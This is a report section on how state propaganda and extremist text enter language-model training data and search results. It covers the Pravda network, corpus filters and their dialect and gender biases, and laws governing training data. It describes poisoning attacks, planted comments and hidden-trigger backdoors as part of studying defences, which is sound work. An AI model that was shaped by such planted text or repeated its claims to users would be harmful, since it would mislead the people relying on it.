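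Some of the text in training corpora is state propaganda. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a corpus derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long passages with articles the Chinese authorities had scripted or promoted. They found 3.1 million such documents, or 1.64% of the total. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions.

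They then gave Llama 2 13B extra pretraining on scripted articles, followed by standard post-training in English. After 6,400 articles, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. This is good evidence that published propaganda can change a model's politics and that the change can survive post-training. But the articles were concentrated in a final stage of pretraining, and an attacker might need many more if they were scattered through a full corpus. The Chinese government can also draw on a whole media system, and Waight and colleagues think its influence on AI has so far been unintentional.

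### The Pravda network in training data

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to influence AI. Its hundreds of websites repost pro-Kremlin material, often in machine translation, and have targeted more than 80 countries and regions, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025). DFRLab is a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

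Reports often confuse text that a model learned in training with text that a chatbot found through web search. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline but quotes a statement about "retrieved data". The distinction matters because blocking a site removes it from search results but doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

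The evidence on training is thin. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that the number of English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of the roughly 2 billion items in each monthly Common Crawl release. DFRLab nevertheless says the pages will "almost certainly skew" future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is plausible for obscure stories that few other sites cover, but less so for the war in Ukraine as a whole.

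DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned the Pravda pages, because the large base model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, had a training cutoff of December 2023, before most of them existed. It tried older propaganda instead, giving the model the opening of an article and checking whether it could continue it:

- The model reproduced almost word for word an article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023.
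- It could not reproduce text from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, despite nearly 10,000 archived pages. This doesn't prove that Meta had filtered them out, since models don't memorise everything they read.
- Common Crawl had saved many pages from Glassbridge, a network of pro-China sites, but they were mostly empty. The sites loaded their articles with scripts that the crawler did not run.

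These tests show that some propaganda gets into models and that chance plays a large part. They show that the model can reproduce the RT article, not that it treats the article's claims as true.

Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions, provide better evidence of intent. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg investigation of the documents, reports that the company planned about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany to influence search engines and chatbots. It also planned sites resembling Wikipedia, at least three of which went online before their hosting provider blocked them.

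### The Pravda network in search results

Most studies of the network test chatbots that can search the web, and their results differ greatly. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

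Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues dispute NewsGuard's figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They say NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts and failed to separate answers that repeated a false claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test of four chatbots, 5% of 416 answers supported a Kremlin claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually without endorsing the claim. Almost all the citations were in answers to questions about obscure details that matched Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids (subjects on which reliable sources have published little) rather than successful manipulation.

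The two explanations, manipulation and data voids, overlap more than this suggests. A propagandist who invents a story creates a data void, because no newspaper has covered that story. Planted text should also work best on obscure subjects, where it has little competition, so finding it there is weak evidence against manipulation. The test used only 13 prompts, and it provides little evidence about training because the chatbots could search the web.

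A much larger study also found low rates. For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of answers matched Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. But the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) reports in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) that two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers on subjects chosen for their lack of mainstream coverage. GDI examined only 128 such answers from each model.

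Taken together, the studies suggest that most people asking about the war will rarely encounter the network's claims, while someone asking about an invented scandal in a small country could easily do so. Data voids may also be growing. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, studied pages from state media, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, in English web crawls. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of these pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The latest jump came mainly from independent outlets refusing crawlers, the same pattern as with reputable news sites generally. (Using 2022 judgements of which outlets are controlled, the rise is from 33% to 82%.)

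State media make up 0.19% of English pages, but 7.8% of Belarusian and 17.8% of Uyghur ones. In languages with so little text online, an organised group would need far fewer pages to have a large influence.

### Defences and what they miss

Provenance records show where and when a crawler collected each document, so a developer can exclude a source or trace its text later. When Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues built a model for 34 European languages, they blocked sites linked to Russian propaganda (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining text, so they removed whole groups of Russian documents on subjects such as geopolitics, history and war. These groups made up about 5% of their Russian documents and probably included honest reporting.

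Blocking a site does not remove text that other sites also carry. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state material came from known government or news sites. In *SWARM* (2026), a collection of 2,183 search results in nine languages, a blocklist missed most of the results that supported Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites carried it too. A blocklist would also miss a comment planted on a respectable page, because the comment has that page's address.

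Deduplication should help against a network that reposts the same articles, but developers often apply it only within each crawl, so a page collected in several crawls can still appear many times. Li, Haider and colleagues found 118 million state media articles, and removing duplicates across crawls would leave 58 million. Removing duplicate pages made no difference in Graf and colleagues' tests, because each comment was on a different page. Comparing individual paragraphs would catch identical comments, but not translations or reworded versions.

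Developers could also remove comments before training or filter them separately from the main text, as Graf and colleagues suggest. Removing them would stop outsiders from planting text through comments, but it would also discard a lot of genuine conversation and do nothing about sites that propagandists own. Website owners can help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people post, though a determined group can still create accounts and post slowly. WordPress appears on 85% of the pages with comments, so safer default settings there would reach many of these pages.

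Trusted snapshots are stored copies of sources that a developer has reason to think are clean. They protect against later tampering, such as when someone buys a lapsed web address that a published data set still points to. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. But a snapshot preserves any earlier tampering. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Old snapshots also lack recent news, the Pravda network's main subject.

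Some developers use a language model to rewrite training text and improve its quality. This removes crude attacks much better than persuasive ones. In Graf and colleagues' tests, gibberish attacks survived rewriting in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

Finally, developers can audit a crawl before using it, as DFRLab recommends. An audit finds only the campaigns that someone thinks to look for, and it can also count unrelated pages. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched Common Crawl for 306 web addresses linked to the Pravda network and found nearly 2 million documents from 2024. According to his footnote, only about 2.68% of them were clearly propaganda. About a third were in Ukrainian and another third in Slovak, so the search probably caught ordinary newspapers with "Pravda" ("truth") in their names.

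Testing the finished model may reveal a general political slant that an audit missed, but probably not a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker knows.

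## Who decides what is representative, and whose speech filters remove

Filtering planted or extremist text out of a corpus requires a view of what the corpus should contain. "Representative" has several meanings, so a developer who wants a representative corpus has to say whom the data represents and in what respect. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the word's history in surveys and politics and conclude that it "can rarely stand alone".

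### Three meanings of "representative"

"Representative" can mean that a corpus is a statistical match for a population, with each group and opinion having the same share of the text as it has of the population. It can also mean coverage, which is having enough text from every group for the model to understand its members, so a small group may need more than its proportional share. A third meaning is agreement with widely shared norms, such as equal rights.

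These aims can conflict. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 20 belong to a religious minority, and 60% of the other 980 think the minority should not be allowed to vote. Everyone writes one page on the question, and a developer builds a corpus from the pages.

| Aim | Text the developer uses | Share written by the minority | Share against the minority's right to vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical match | Every page once | 2% | 59% |
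| Coverage | Half from the minority, half from everyone else | 50% | 30% |
| Agreement with equal rights | Only pages that accept equal voting rights | 5% | 0% |

59% of the time, a model that matched the first corpus perfectly would generate arguments against the minority's right to vote. This would happen because the corpus faithfully samples a prejudiced majority, even with no sampling error and no extremist movement. The third corpus removes the prejudice, but a model trained on it could not accurately describe how most of the town thinks, which the minority might badly need to know. The norm also can't come from a count of opinions, because if "widely shared" meant whatever most residents believe about the minority, the prejudice would be the norm.

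Chasalow and Levy describe *Middletown*, Robert and Helen Lynd's 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, which many readers took as a portrait of typical America. The Lynds chose Muncie partly for its small Black and foreign-born population, and left Black residents out of their results. When they asked schoolchildren whether the white race was the best on earth, 66% of the boys said yes. Including the Black pupils would have made the sample more accurate, but it probably wouldn't have changed the majority answer.

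Accurate data can also be the wrong basis for a decision. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the standard price for two-thirds of the standard benefit, citing their higher death rates. Campaigners replied that those rates could change now that slavery had ended, and that equal treatment was a right regardless of the rates.

Anyone arguing that a chatbot is safe needs to show that its training data covers the people it serves, because it may otherwise misunderstand some of them. They also need to show that its behaviour follows shared norms, because it may otherwise argue for whatever views its data contains. Matching each view's share of the data to its share of the population guarantees neither coverage nor shared norms. If one person in 1,000 held extremist views, the estimated 1 in 2,000 documents in Dolma that are extremist or hateful would under-represent them,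 but that would be no reason to add more. Matching matters more for a model meant to predict public opinion. Comparing the shares is also a useful check, because a group that supplies far more than its share of the text may be trying to influence the model.

### Dialects, word lists and "quality"

Filters can reduce coverage by removing some groups' text more often than others'. Much of the early evidence concerns African-American English. Xu and colleagues tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic after pretraining. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. One method multiplied perplexity on harmless tweets by 2.1 for those in white-aligned English and by 4.3 for those that mentioned minorities. Another method, at its strongest setting, raised the ratio of GPT-2's perplexity on African-American English to its perplexity on equivalent white-aligned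 tweets from about 3 to almost 400.

Those methods changed a finished model, but corpus filters can have a similar bias. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes how the makers of C4 discarded every page that contained any word on a public list of obscene terms. It also provides a version of C4 without that filter, so the filter's effect can be measured. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on both versions. Their counts imply that the word list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those classified as African-American.

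The 37% figure is uncertain because the classifier made many mistakes. Three native speakers checked a sample of the texts it selected and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. But the pattern extends beyond one word list. Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African-American English than white-aligned English.

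Some of these filters assess quality, not toxicity. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined the widely used quality filter for GPT-3 and argued that such filters favour text by a narrow, powerful part of society. The newer results complicate this a little, because two of the three filters that did not disadvantage African-American English used Wikipedia as an example of good writing.

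Quality filters are also a poor substitute for safety filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained one quality filter on Wikipedia and another on web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all the sentences tested and about 90% of those that toxicity filters had flagged. The Reddit filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of flagged ones. Both removed unflagged sentences at a higher rate than flagged ones.

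Turning off the filters would not be enough to provide coverage. Even after C4's word list had filtered the data, the native speakers judged 28.9% of the African-American texts they assessed inappropriate for a model to generate, and 24.5% stereotypical or harmful. They thought about half were probably not written by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the dialect to sell things. Deas and colleagues also cite a study in which African-American users preferred chatbots that replied in white-aligned English, so a model may need to understand a dialect well without replying in it.

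### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

Stranisci and colleagues compared four corpus filters with three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. They searched about 103,000 English web documents for sentences that mentioned people's gender or region of origin. The table shows how often each system flagged sentences about different groups. The obscenity list is the one used for C4.

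| System | Type | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase slur list | Filter | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Obscenity list | Filter | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Dolma's classifier | Filter | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | Filter | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guardrail | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
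| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The obscenity list was the only filter that flagged both transgender people and women much more often. All three guardrails also flagged both groups much more often, so a chatbot's operator could suppress the same groups again after training.

The percentages are easy to misread because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. Suppose the obscenity list flags 200 of 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the other filters flag another 200 about the first group and none about the second. The list's rate would be 50% for the first group and 100% for the second, even though it flagged the same number about each. The guardrails' higher rates may likewise reflect sexual language in the sentences the list selected.

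Stranisci and Hardmeier's earlier test avoids this problem because it started from all mentions of people with Wikipedia pages. The same obscenity list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, a much smaller gap than the audit's percentages might suggest. A pornography filter should produce some of that gap, since pornographic acting was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters removed.

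The audit also asked two linguistics students which of 500 sentences they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of those that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged. These figures probably overstate the systems' errors, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Two students also cannot represent the groups concerned. But MD-Judge also identified 2,948 sentences as toxic or demeaning that all four filters had missed.

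### Borderline text

Filters can remove valuable text that looks extremist and miss extremist text that looks harmless. Four of the 30 documents that Mattheis read for the Dolma study were news reports. One described Afghan clerics who threatened violence after the government released a man jailed for converting to Christianity. A filter that removed the report because of the threat would also remove the account of who made the threat and how the police responded.

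Counter-speech, which argues against extremism, can be harder to recognise. In one document, a writer warned an opponent that shutting people out of politics and wealth would end in "a bloody revolution". Mattheis read the document as a response to extremism and polarisation and considered it acceptable training data, but another reader could reasonably take it as a threat.

Victims' testimony often repeats the abuse it describes. A filter that discards every page containing a listed word would delete a survivor's account for quoting a single obscenity. In the audit, the students cited first-person testimony as a reason to keep 16 sentences.

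The opposite problem arises when a good source contains bad text. One example is the investigators' archive of leaked extremist chats found in Dolma. A crawler may collect the chats without the explanation around them, and a model would then learn from them as if they were ordinary conversation.

Text meant to make extreme ideas look normal is the hardest to filter, because its writers often word it to stay within platforms' rules. Mattheis found one such document.

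A filter broad enough to catch this material would also remove ordinary political speech. One sentence in the audit claimed that the Democratic Party was using asylum to bring in foreigners as part of a voter drive. No filter flagged it, but all three guardrails did. A student wanted to keep it because removing it would lose a political point of view. The sentence also resembles a mild version of the "great replacement" conspiracy theory, which claims that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants. Both readings are defensible, so a developer makes a political choice whether they keep or delete the sentence. The students cited political viewpoint as a reason to keep 54 sentences and political slant as a reason to remove 17.

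### The cost to counter-extremism work

Moderators need software that can interpret extremists' coded language. For *IYKYK*, de Kock, Riabi and colleagues (2026) collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Specialists in each forum's rhetoric checked 3,050 candidate words per forum and identified 1,401 coded terms from Incels and 399 from Stormfront.

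The researchers asked seven general-purpose models to pick out the coded terms. The best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. Incels was easier partly because its users build many words from stock parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx". Without the words containing the most common parts, the best score for Incels fell to 71.0%.

Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7% of the Incels terms when given only the word and a general explanation of in-group language, and 90.3% when given full instructions and ten example posts. With the same help, it correctly defined 73.5% of the terms from Stormfront, where users rely more on acronyms and symbols. Some mistakes could be dangerous. "Going ER" means carrying out an attack on women like the mass murder committed by Elliot Rodger, but Llama 3.3 translated it as experiencing extreme distress or rage. More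 examples did not always help. All ten posts for "apache", which can be a transphobic joke, happened to be about actual helicopters.

Further training on the forum posts, known as domain training, also helped. De Kock and colleagues trained a smaller classifier on about 18 million of the posts, then trained it to grade how radical a text was. Its F1 score rose from 56.4% to 60.0%, and the best version reached 62.1%. The test texts were mainly jihadist and far-right, so some of what it learned carried over to other ideologies. But these scores are too low for a platform to use the classifier to remove posts automatically, and on a related task, training on Stormfront alone gave no improvement.

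De Kock and colleagues suggest that filtering toxic text from pretraining data contributes to the difficulty, but they did not test this by comparing filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model. New slang may also be too rare or too recent for models to learn from any general corpus. The stronger evidence that filtering harms detection is Longpre and colleagues' finding that stricter filters made models worse at recognising toxicity. The gains from ten example posts suggest that a moderator can supply some of the missing knowledge, but only after noticing the term and finding posts that use it. Most of the models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

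### Separate models for detection

De Kock and colleagues propose separate models for writing text and for monitoring extremism. A developer could then strictly filter the training data for its public chatbot without weakening the model that moderators use to detect extremism. De Kock's team releases its own data and models only to verified researchers who agree to use them responsibly.

The proposal works best for classifiers like the one in the experiment, which assigns labels and is poorly suited to writing propaganda. Leaking such a classifier would do limited harm, although extremists could use it to test which posts escape detection. A model that explains coded posts in full sentences is riskier, because training it on millions of forum posts could produce something close to GPT-4chan. Restricting access to the model would not stop extremists from building their own, since the posts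 are public.

Ordinary chatbots also need some of this knowledge. On Incels, "roping" means suicide, so a chatbot that didn't know the term could miss a user's plan to kill himself. A company could have its chatbot consult the restricted classifier, but the chatbot would then depend on a system that few outsiders could check. The people whom filters already misread would have the most reason to want it checked. De Kock and colleagues warn that such tools could lead to unjust profiling or pre-emptive prosecution. Restricted classifiers are therefore a useful addition for moderators if independent researchers can test them for bias, but general models still need to understand extremist language.

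### Making the decisions fairer

Narrower definitions of what to remove would reduce some errors. A developer could filter pornography, slurs and extremist ideology separately, instead of deleting everything that matches one broad list. In the audit, the slur list and both trained classifiers showed little sign of the obscenity list's bias against transgender people and women. But a narrow definition would let through more of the writing that makes extreme ideas look normal.

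Published criteria let outsiders find errors that a developer missed. Researchers could compare C4 with and without its word list only because both versions were public. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey, most developers now disclose much less. Publishing removal rates, as Stranisci and colleagues want, would be a reasonable compromise, because it would reveal bias without showing propagandists exactly which wording gets through.

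Appeals are difficult because people get no notice when a filter drops their pages. Appeals would work better for newspapers, archives or community groups that could challenge a rule affecting many documents. Some groups may not want to appeal, because including people's data can expose them to surveillance or exploitation, as Chasalow and Levy point out. Developers should not assume that every group wants more coverage.

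Expert reviewers can catch mistakes without waiting for complaints. They can't read every removed document, but they could estimate the error rate for each group to within about five percentage points by checking 400 random removals. The choice of reviewers matters. In the study by Deas and colleagues, native speakers largely agreed on whether a text sounded like a native speaker's. But they agreed no more often than chance would predict on whether it was stereotypical or harmful, so relying on one expert would have hidden their disagreement.

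Labelling borderline text is often better than deleting it, since experiments that added comments to pretraining data suggest that models learn from harmful text and the response to it together. A mistaken label also does less damage than a mistaken deletion, because the document stays in the corpus, but it still does some. If a classifier attached warning tags to harmless posts in African-American English, and the developer then steered the model away from text likely to carry those tags, the model would learn to avoid the dialect.

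Public input can help set the norms behind all these choices, but the organisers must decide whom to ask. They might invite people in proportion to the population, include every affected group, or give extra weight to people harmed by past decisions. Chasalow and Levy warn that consultation can make a decision look legitimate without giving participants any power over it. They also note that protecting rights may require legal advocates from outside the affected group.

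People can reasonably vote on some questions, such as how readily a chatbot should quote obscene song lyrics, but voting is a poor way to decide whether a minority deserves equal treatment. In the imaginary town, a fair vote would produce a filter that reflects the majority's prejudice, so basic rights have to limit what public input can decide.

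## What laws and developers' practice require of training data

Governments have begun to regulate training data, mostly by making companies describe it. Of the measures below, only China's standard limits how much harmful text a source may contain, and only a British proposal, which has not become law, deals directly with people who build hateful models on purpose.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Start date |
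|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, public summary of training content | Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign it | July 2025 |
| China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Providers of generative AI services to the public | 1 November 2025 |
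| Jonathan Hall's proposed UK offence | Anyone who makes, trains or supplies a program designed to stir up hatred | Not law |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Nobody (voluntary) | July 2024 |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI for public use | 1 January 2026 |
| US federal procurement rules | Companies selling language models to federal agencies | Order of July 2025, guidance of December 2025 |

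### The European Union

Article 10 of the AI Act comes closest to a legal test of representativeness. Training data for a high-risk system must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. Providers must also examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm fundamental rights.

These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration now have until December 2027, and systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. The Omnibus also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*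 (2026). That should make it easier to check whether a data set underrepresents a religious or ethnic minority.

Article 10 would do little about extremist chatbots. A general chatbot is not high-risk just because it discusses politics, so the article would not normally apply to Grok or to Gab's Arya. The test also depends on the system's purpose, so it can show that a hiring tool's data neglects older applicants, but not whether a purpose is acceptable. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model will also rarely know what data the model was pretrained on.

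The requirement to publish a public summary applies more widely, to every provider of a general-purpose model, including providers of open-weight models. In the European Commission's July 2025 template, providers list the top 10% of web domains by amount of text collected, with a shorter list for small companies, and describe in general terms how they avoided or removed illegal content.

An outsider could use the list to spot a large propaganda network or forum, but probably not contamination as scattered as Dolma's. Much extremist text is legal, so a provider could fully describe its measures against illegal content without mentioning that text.

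The code of practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most powerful models and lists filtering training data as one possible safeguard. Signatories must assess several risks, including harmful manipulation, but they choose their own filters. In the copyright chapter, they promise to obey robots.txt, the file websites use to refuse crawlers. This protects publishers, but it may make the data less representative, since reputable news sites are the most likely to refuse.

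The EU's AI Act bans some types of system outright. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains that, from 2 December 2026, the Act prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The list of bans does not include extremist propaganda, though an older ban on seriously harmful manipulation might cover some radicalising chatbots.

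### China's 5% rule

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is much more specific. A provider must check a random sample from each source, such as a web domain or an open data set, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. After collection, the provider must sample again and discard any source that exceeds the same limit.

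Providers can check the samples by hand, with keywords or with a classifier. The standard sets no minimum sample size for a source, so a small sample can let through a source just over the limit. A source with 6% prohibited content would pass a check of 100 random documents about 44% of the time, but it would pass a check of 4,000 less than 1% of the time.

Providers must then filter all the data that remains. To test the result, an assessor reviews at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Automated checks cover at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of the data checked must pass. The recommended keyword list has at least 10,000 entries, and providers should update it weekly.

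The source rule would exclude a dedicated extremist forum but have little effect on scattered documents. If Chinese assessors read 4,000 documents from a corpus with Dolma's estimated rate of 1 in 2,000, they would expect to find about two extremist or hateful ones, while the standard allows 160 unacceptable documents of all kinds in a sample that size. The 5% limit would not stop someone from planting a few hundred pages across respectable sites either. Providers must also inspect their models for backdoors.

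The 5% limit applies to content that promotes terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred, but also to content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, undermines national unity or harms the national image. A site that campaigns for Taiwanese independence could therefore fail the same test as a jihadist forum. This makes the corpus less representative of the full range of political views.

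The standard also requires providers to test their models on at least 500 questions that they should not refuse, including questions about China's political system, beliefs and history. But after this filtering, a model that answers them will have been trained on little writing by the government's critics. That would probably strengthen the effect that Waight and colleagues found from state-scripted articles.

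GB/T standards are formally recommendations, but they can become binding in practice when regulators refer to them, as the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions points out. This standard supports the system under which companies register public AI services with the authorities. Its translators at Georgetown University think it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies. The standard applies to people who provide services to the public, so it would not cover a group using its own model in private.

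### The British proposal

Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, has looked most closely at who should be criminally liable for an extremist model. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025), he examines whether existing law applies at each stage, from the model's training data to its users.

Hall considers the people who gather huge corpora for general models "too remote" from any eventual terrorism to prosecute. Someone who supplies a data set tailored to make a model produce terrorist content, or who trains a chatbot for that purpose, is a better candidate for prosecution. Users who corrupt a model together, as Tay's users did, may be morally to blame, but he thinks responsibility is usually too widely spread to prosecute them without proof of a common plan.

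Existing law covers some of this conduct but leaves a gap around persuasion. A person who adapts a model to give attack instructions can commit an offence by possessing it, even without planning an attack. But British law on encouraging terrorism requires a person to publish or distribute a statement, and the trainer of a chatbot doesn't know what it will write. If a user talks privately with a chatbot built to radicalise him, no one else receives the text. Neither the user nor the trainer would normally commit a terrorism offence, unless the user began preparing an attack or obtained instructions for one.

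Hall suggests basing a new offence on section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply hacking tools for criminal use. Prosecutors do not have to connect the toolmaker to a particular attack. Hall would treat training a model as adapting it, so the new offence could cover fine-tuning.

Hall first considered an offence limited to terrorist content, but saw two problems. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that someone had designed a chatbot to produce the narrow range of text that terrorism law prohibits. And if intention alone were enough, the offence could catch the maker of any popular chatbot, who can be virtually certain that one of its millions of users will misuse it. He therefore prefers an offence of making or supplying a program *specifically designed* to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality. This would cover most terrorist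 propaganda without labelling the offender a terrorist.

The proposal would apply well to a project like FuehrerLLM if its makers were in Britain, but less well to polite extremism. The existing English offence of stirring up racial hatred requires threatening, abusive or insulting words, and the offences for religion and sexual orientation require threatening words and an intention to stir up hatred. A new offence that used the same definitions might not cover a chatbot that argued calmly for expelling a minority. It would also need to protect researchers such as the Middlebury team, who trained extremist models to study them.

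Hall was cautious about the need for a new law. In July 2025 he knew of no chatbot designed for terrorist radicalisation, and he warned that badly drafted offences could drive AI developers out of the country. He still saw a case for acting early, because isolated people, including children, might be especially vulnerable to such a chatbot.

In *The Government Response to the Annual Report* (Home Office, December 2025), the Home Secretary acknowledged that terrorism law is hard to apply to "upstream" people such as developers and data engineers. She agreed to include Hall's recommendation in the department's work on AI legislation but gave no date or draft.

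Parliament has since created a similar offence covering programs for creating child sexual abuse images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply such a program, with a maximum sentence of five years. The section did not come into force when the Act became law in April 2026. This offence shows that lawmakers can write a law about a model without requiring prosecutors to prove what a particular user did with it. But the law already defines an illegal image of a child fairly precisely, whereas deciding whether a text stirs up hatred depends much more on its wording and context.

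In March 2026 the House of Lords also voted, by 203 to 148, to create a broader offence of supplying a chatbot that promotes terrorism or whose maker has not assessed that risk. The government objected that people could be guilty without intent or knowledge, de Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*. Unlike Hall's offence, this one could have applied to mainstream chatbots that fail by accident. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records that in April peers voted by 121 to 115 against insisting on a group of amendments, which appears to have ended the proposal.

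The government instead took a power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services by regulation. *Round 2* (2026), a note on the plan by Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, points out that the power does not itself outlaw possessing or passing on tools designed to create illegal content. The power seems intended to put duties on the companies that run chatbots.

### The United States

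NIST, the US federal standards agency, published its generative AI profile in July 2024, with hundreds of suggested actions. One is to assess how much extremist, violent or obscene material the training data contains, which is close to what Nikolaev and Mattheis did. Few official documents mention the problem so directly. The advice is voluntary and sets no acceptable level for such material.

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must include the sources or owners of the data sets, when the developer collected them, and whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them. A developer could comply by stating that it filtered the data for safety, without reporting what it removed.

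Unusually, AB 2013 also applies to people who substantially modify an existing system for public use, including by fine-tuning. If Gab fine-tuned the model behind its chatbot Arya and offers it to Californians, Gab should have to publish a summary of the training data. That summary would help settle whether Arya's views come from training or instructions. But the law does not prohibit any kind of data, and it contains no penalties of its own, so enforcement would depend on other laws.

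The federal procurement rules concern a model's answers more than its data. A July 2025 executive order by President Trump requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Under guidance issued in December, agencies must put these terms into contracts.

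A model with a deliberate and hidden extremist slant would clearly break the neutrality rule. An unintended slant from an unbalanced corpus might not, because the rule is about what developers do intentionally. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so the government's politics influence what counts as neutral. Supporters of an extremist movement could avoid the rule by not selling their chatbot to federal agencies.

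### What developers disclose

The largest companies say they filter training data but give few details. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, describes using safety classifiers to keep out harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors. Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 mention "deduplication and classification". xAI's card for Grok 4 uses similar terms, and Google's for Gemini 3 Pro mentions safety filtering. None of these cards gives the share of documents removed for extremism or an error rate for different dialects.

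Companies have been more open about filtering information on weapons. OpenAI disclosed that it had filtered dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data for its gpt-oss models, reusing filters from GPT-4o. In August 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on filtering out information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The focus on weapons fits the evidence on what filters do best, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company has looked for extremist text.

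Open projects publish far more. The Dolma and Olmo 3 teams released their data and described their filters, so other researchers could count what remained. Developers can also use *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021), a questionnaire for documenting data, with questions about whether a sample is representative, how its makers checked this, and whether it contains offensive or threatening material. The answers would be more useful than a general promise of safety filtering, without giving a propagandist the exact rules to evade.

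Disclosure should cover the finished model as well. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026) recommends that developers test for the ways particular movements use AI and publish the results in system cards. Many safeguards screen for obvious names, slogans or attack plans. Jihadists, neo-Nazis and violent misogynists use different language and symbols, so a single score for "violent extremism" could hide a serious weakness.

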